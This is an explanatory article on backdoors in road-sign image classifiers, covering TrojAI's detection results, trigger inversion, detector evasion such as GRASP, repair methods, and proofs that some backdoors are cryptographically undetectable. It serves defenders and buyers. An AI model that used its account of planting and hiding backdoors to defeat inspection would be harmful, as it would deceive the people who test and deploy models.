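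Random sampling offers little protection because a failure rate measured on randomly chosen signs holds only for the roads as they were during sampling. Once someone starts putting yellow squares on stop signs, the operational distribution changes and the measured rate no longer applies.

### Why a search near correct images misses the trigger

Most robustness tests don't cover changes as large as the yellow square. Painting it on a red sign changes some pixel values by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual L∞ limit is about 0.03. A classifier could therefore satisfy the local robustness claim around every seed and still have the backdoor.

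A search guided by scores can make larger changes, but it depends on the score rising gradually as the image changes. If a faint or half-finished square barely raises the score for "speed limit sign", the score won't guide the search towards completing the square. A generator that stops at the first wrong label may also end the search too early, because it will usually find an ordinary error before the hidden behaviour.

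Generators that search a latent space can also miss hidden behaviour, because they produce images that resemble their training photographs. If a generator trained on clean photographs puts a yellow square on one stop sign in ten million, a batch of 10,000 stop signs has about a 0.1% chance of including one with the square.

How hard the backdoor's trigger is to guess depends mostly on what the tester knows about it. Suppose the trigger is a plain yellow square of 4 by 4 pixels that works anywhere on a stop sign. With three colour values per pixel, it has 48 values. Assume the backdoor activates only if each value is within 0.1 of the right one, and that every guess is independent.

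- A tester who fills a patch of the right size with random pixels succeeds with probability 0.2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁴. A billion attempts would almost certainly fail.
- A tester who guesses that the trigger is a plain square needs only the right colour and size. With a random colour and ten possible sizes, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2³/10 = 0.0008, and 3,000 attempts have a 91% chance of finding the trigger.

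Real backdoors often respond to rough copies of the trigger, which makes both searches easier. But the second tester succeeds only by guessing the right kind of trigger, which could instead have been a texture, an odd shape or a tint over the whole picture.

### How TrojAI built its test models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings of TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020. TrojAI asked research teams to write software that inspects a finished network and estimates the probability that it has a backdoor. It concentrated on finished networks because organisations often buy or download them without seeing the training data.

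NIST and its partners built 19,264 test models for many tasks, and about half of the models had backdoors. For the early image rounds, they trained networks on pictures of traffic signs placed in front of street scenes. Most triggers were coloured polygons, and a few were colour filters over the whole image, like those in photo apps. One network could have up to four triggers. Some triggers worked on every class, and others worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour.

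A badly trained network that keeps confusing two signs can look much like one with a backdoor, so the evaluators made the networks as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. They published some models for the teams to practise on and kept the rest on a sealed server, where the teams' programs ran without supervision or internet access.

The main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

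### Weight analysis

*Weight analysis* checks a network's weights for traces of a backdoor without running any images through the network. It summarises each layer with figures such as the mean, spread and largest values of its weights. A second classifier, trained on these figures from many networks known to be clean or backdoored, learns which figures distinguish the two groups.

One simple version adds up the last-layer weights for each class. If a trigger turns every sign into "speed limit sign", that class has to cover a much wider range of features than the others, and its total is often unusually large. The total may not stand out as clearly if the trigger works only on stop signs.

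Weight analysis can be very accurate on familiar networks. In the image round of September 2022, a linear classifier that compared each network with a clean reference model reached an AUC of 0.99. That round supplied 288 labelled networks for practice, but a vehicle maker with one delivered classifier would have to train or obtain such a collection itself.

The method also depends on how the networks were trained. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's answers, so two networks trained from different random starts may store the same feature in different positions. On vision transformers trained this way to recognise German road signs, the linear method scored 0.44, no better than guessing. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the score to 0.90, but on the ResNets from September 2022 it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80. Detection also tends to be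 harder in larger networks, because they can spread a backdoor over more weights.

### Trigger inversion

*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network. The program starts with clean images of one class and looks for a single small pattern that makes the network give all of them the same wrong label. A common form uses a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

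*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*

For a suspected target label *t*, the program then solves

minimise over *m* and *p*: Σᵢ *L*(*N*(*x*ᵢ′), *t*) + *c* · size(*m*)

Here *L* is the loss for label *t*, and *c* sets the weight of the penalty on mask size. If a 16-pixel patch is enough to make the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs, while every other pair of classes needs at least 200 pixels, the small patch suggests a backdoor.

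Trigger inversion uses gradients to push images towards a wrong label, as HyNeA and some other test generators do. However, it must find one change that works on many images, whereas a test generator may change each seed differently. It also measures closeness differently, by penalising the area of the change and letting the pixels inside the patch take any value. Its result is evidence about the whole network, while a failing input proves an error on one image.

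Results from both methods need checking. A patch that hides the word "stop" may remove the information a person needs to read the sign. Ordinary networks with no planted trigger are also vulnerable to adversarial patches. In TrojAI's work on object detection, such patches could succeed on more than half of the images, while reconstructions of real triggers often succeeded on only 50% to 70%. Success rates alone therefore could not always distinguish the two.

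The table gives each team's AUC for trigger inversion in the image classification rounds. A dash means that Reese and colleagues list no result.

| Round | Purdue University | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

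A detector with an AUC of 0.9 on TrojAI's models could still give a buyer mostly false alarms, because half of those models had backdoors and far fewer products probably do. Suppose one delivered classifier in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 80% of backdoored classifiers and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. Among 10,000 deliveries, it would flag eight of the ten backdoored classifiers and 1,998 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 250 would be real.

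Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. It can fail on complex triggers, and an attacker can also make it fail deliberately, as researchers in the programme showed with GRASP. GRASP changes how the network responds near the trigger so that gradients no longer lead the search to it.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

The evaluators also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. Several detectors that did well on their own round did badly on the others. One team's program for December 2020 did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's later programs transferred better. Its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December models.

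These were all image classifiers built by the same organisation, so a commercial network could differ even more from the models a detector was developed on. Many detectors also scored better on the published practice models than on the hidden ones. A vehicle maker can't assume that a detector's published AUC applies to its supplier's network. The maker could train a few networks of the same design, have a colleague add backdoors to some, and check whether the detector identifies those.

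### Natural trojans

Networks can develop trigger-like behaviour without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call this a *natural trojan* and trace it to shortcuts in the training data, such as cows always appearing on grass. The classifier that labels a fly as a bee because of a flower could be a mild example.

Natural trojans caused many false alarms in trigger inversion. Ex-Ray, a tool developed in the programme, tries to filter them out by finding the neurons that normally distinguish two classes. If a reconstructed trigger changes mostly the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. For instance, a patch that turns a 30 km/h sign into an 80 reflects a real difference between the classes. Adding Ex-Ray to three existing detectors improved their accuracy by 2% to 41%, depending on the detector and test.

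A natural trojan is a false alarm for someone looking for sabotage, but the vehicle maker has less reason to ignore it, because an attacker who discovers it can exploit it like a planted trigger. If the altered sign still plainly shows its original class, the supplier has to repair the fault even if nobody planted it.

### Repairing a suspect network

TrojAI scored repairs by *fidelity*, which combines the loss of the backdoor with the accuracy that survives:

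fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before)

*A*₀ and *A*₁ are the shares of triggered images on which the attack works before and after the repair. If a repair cuts this share from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76.

The table compares three methods on image classifiers. The second and third, both developed by SRI, compare the network's activations on each incoming image with those on 300 reference images.

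| Method | Attack still works | Accuracy of backdoored networks | Accuracy of clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing some of the weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Removing weights did the most damage to clean networks, so it is a poor routine precaution for a buyer. Correcting activations worked far better, but SRI had trained that method on 288 networks, half of them with known backdoors of a similar kind, so it is uncertain how well it would work on a very different trigger.

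Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely. They consider no single safeguard sufficient and recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or certification body, check where data and models come from, filter inputs during use and keep watching for unusual behaviour.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

TrojAI's detectors may improve, but some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two levels of access to the model.

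With black-box access, the result covers every training procedure. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that *one-way functions* exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A malicious supplier can then deliver a classifier and get any answer it wants by slightly altering any input. An efficient tester who submits inputs cannot find even one on which this classifier and the honest version differ. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

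The proof relies on digital signatures. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, and finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature. A nearly correct signature has no effect, so a search can't use the classifier's scores to get closer to a valid one. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, which this construction does not try to hide.

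The white-box result is stronger but narrower. Even a tester who has the architecture, all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether a backdoor is present. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. It covers random Fourier features, a method in which the network has one hidden layer with random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it does not cover the deep networks that usually read road signs.

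Further training may not help either. The same paper shows how to turn any network into one of similar size that gives identical answers but whose weights never change under gradient descent. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least see that the weights were not changing, which would be a reason to reject it.

### Later replies

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) shows that an attacker who only plants mislabelled training examples cannot hide the trigger rule in this way. The attack works only if an ordinary training program can learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can then learn it by running the same program. Kaneko's experiments, all on language models, agree with the proof.

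This narrows the threat from poisoned public data, but it doesn't help a buyer find an unknown backdoor, because the buyer would need examples that contain the trigger. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who alter the weights or the random numbers directly, as a dishonest supplier could.

Another response is to remove the backdoor without looking for it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, runs the program to get *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then runs it again to add the two results. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer,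 which is almost certainly right. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the user never submits that pair directly.

The method needs only black-box access and works even against undetectable backdoors, but it requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different inputs. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Nobody has shown that road-sign labels have this kind of structure.

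*Randomized smoothing*, which averages the classifier's answers over noisy copies of an image, requires less structure but gives weaker protection. It can neutralise triggers that change the image much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary signs.

### What assurance costs the buyer

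A vehicle maker that can only submit images can't rule out a backdoor, however many it submits. It needs to get evidence about how the supplier built the network, get access to the weights, or train its own network.

Evidence of origin is usually the cheapest of these. The contract can require records of the training data, the code and everyone who handled the files. These records make tampering riskier, but the maker still has to trust whoever wrote them, and public image collections are too large to check completely. A supplier could instead give a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program, but this would take much more computation than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the maker could supply. Such a proof would be much harder to arrange if the maker is paying for the supplier's own training methods, because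 the two would have to agree on a program that the maker can inspect.

If the maker has the weights, it can run trigger inversion. A classifier for 43 signs has 1,806 ordered pairs of classes, so a full scan at one minute per pair would take about 30 hours. K-Arm, a TrojAI tool that concentrates scanning on the most promising labels, cut scanning times by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier detectors. The larger burdens are persuading the supplier to hand over the weights and paying specialists to investigate false alarms. A clean result makes a simple trigger less likely but does not guarantee that the classifier has no trigger.

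Training a new network from scratch removes any backdoor that exists only in the supplier's weights or random numbers. But the maker needs its own labelled photographs, computers and engineers, and may end up with a less accurate classifier. It also has to check the data, because a new network can learn a backdoor from poisoned photographs. Fine-tuning the delivered network costs much less but may leave the backdoor in place.

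How much of this is worth buying depends on how the car uses the classifier's answer. If the unit only displays the speed limit, records from a trusted supplier may be enough. If the car uses the answer to decide whether to stop, the maker has good reason to insist on getting the weights or to train its own network, and to make sure that a single misread sign cannot cancel the braking.
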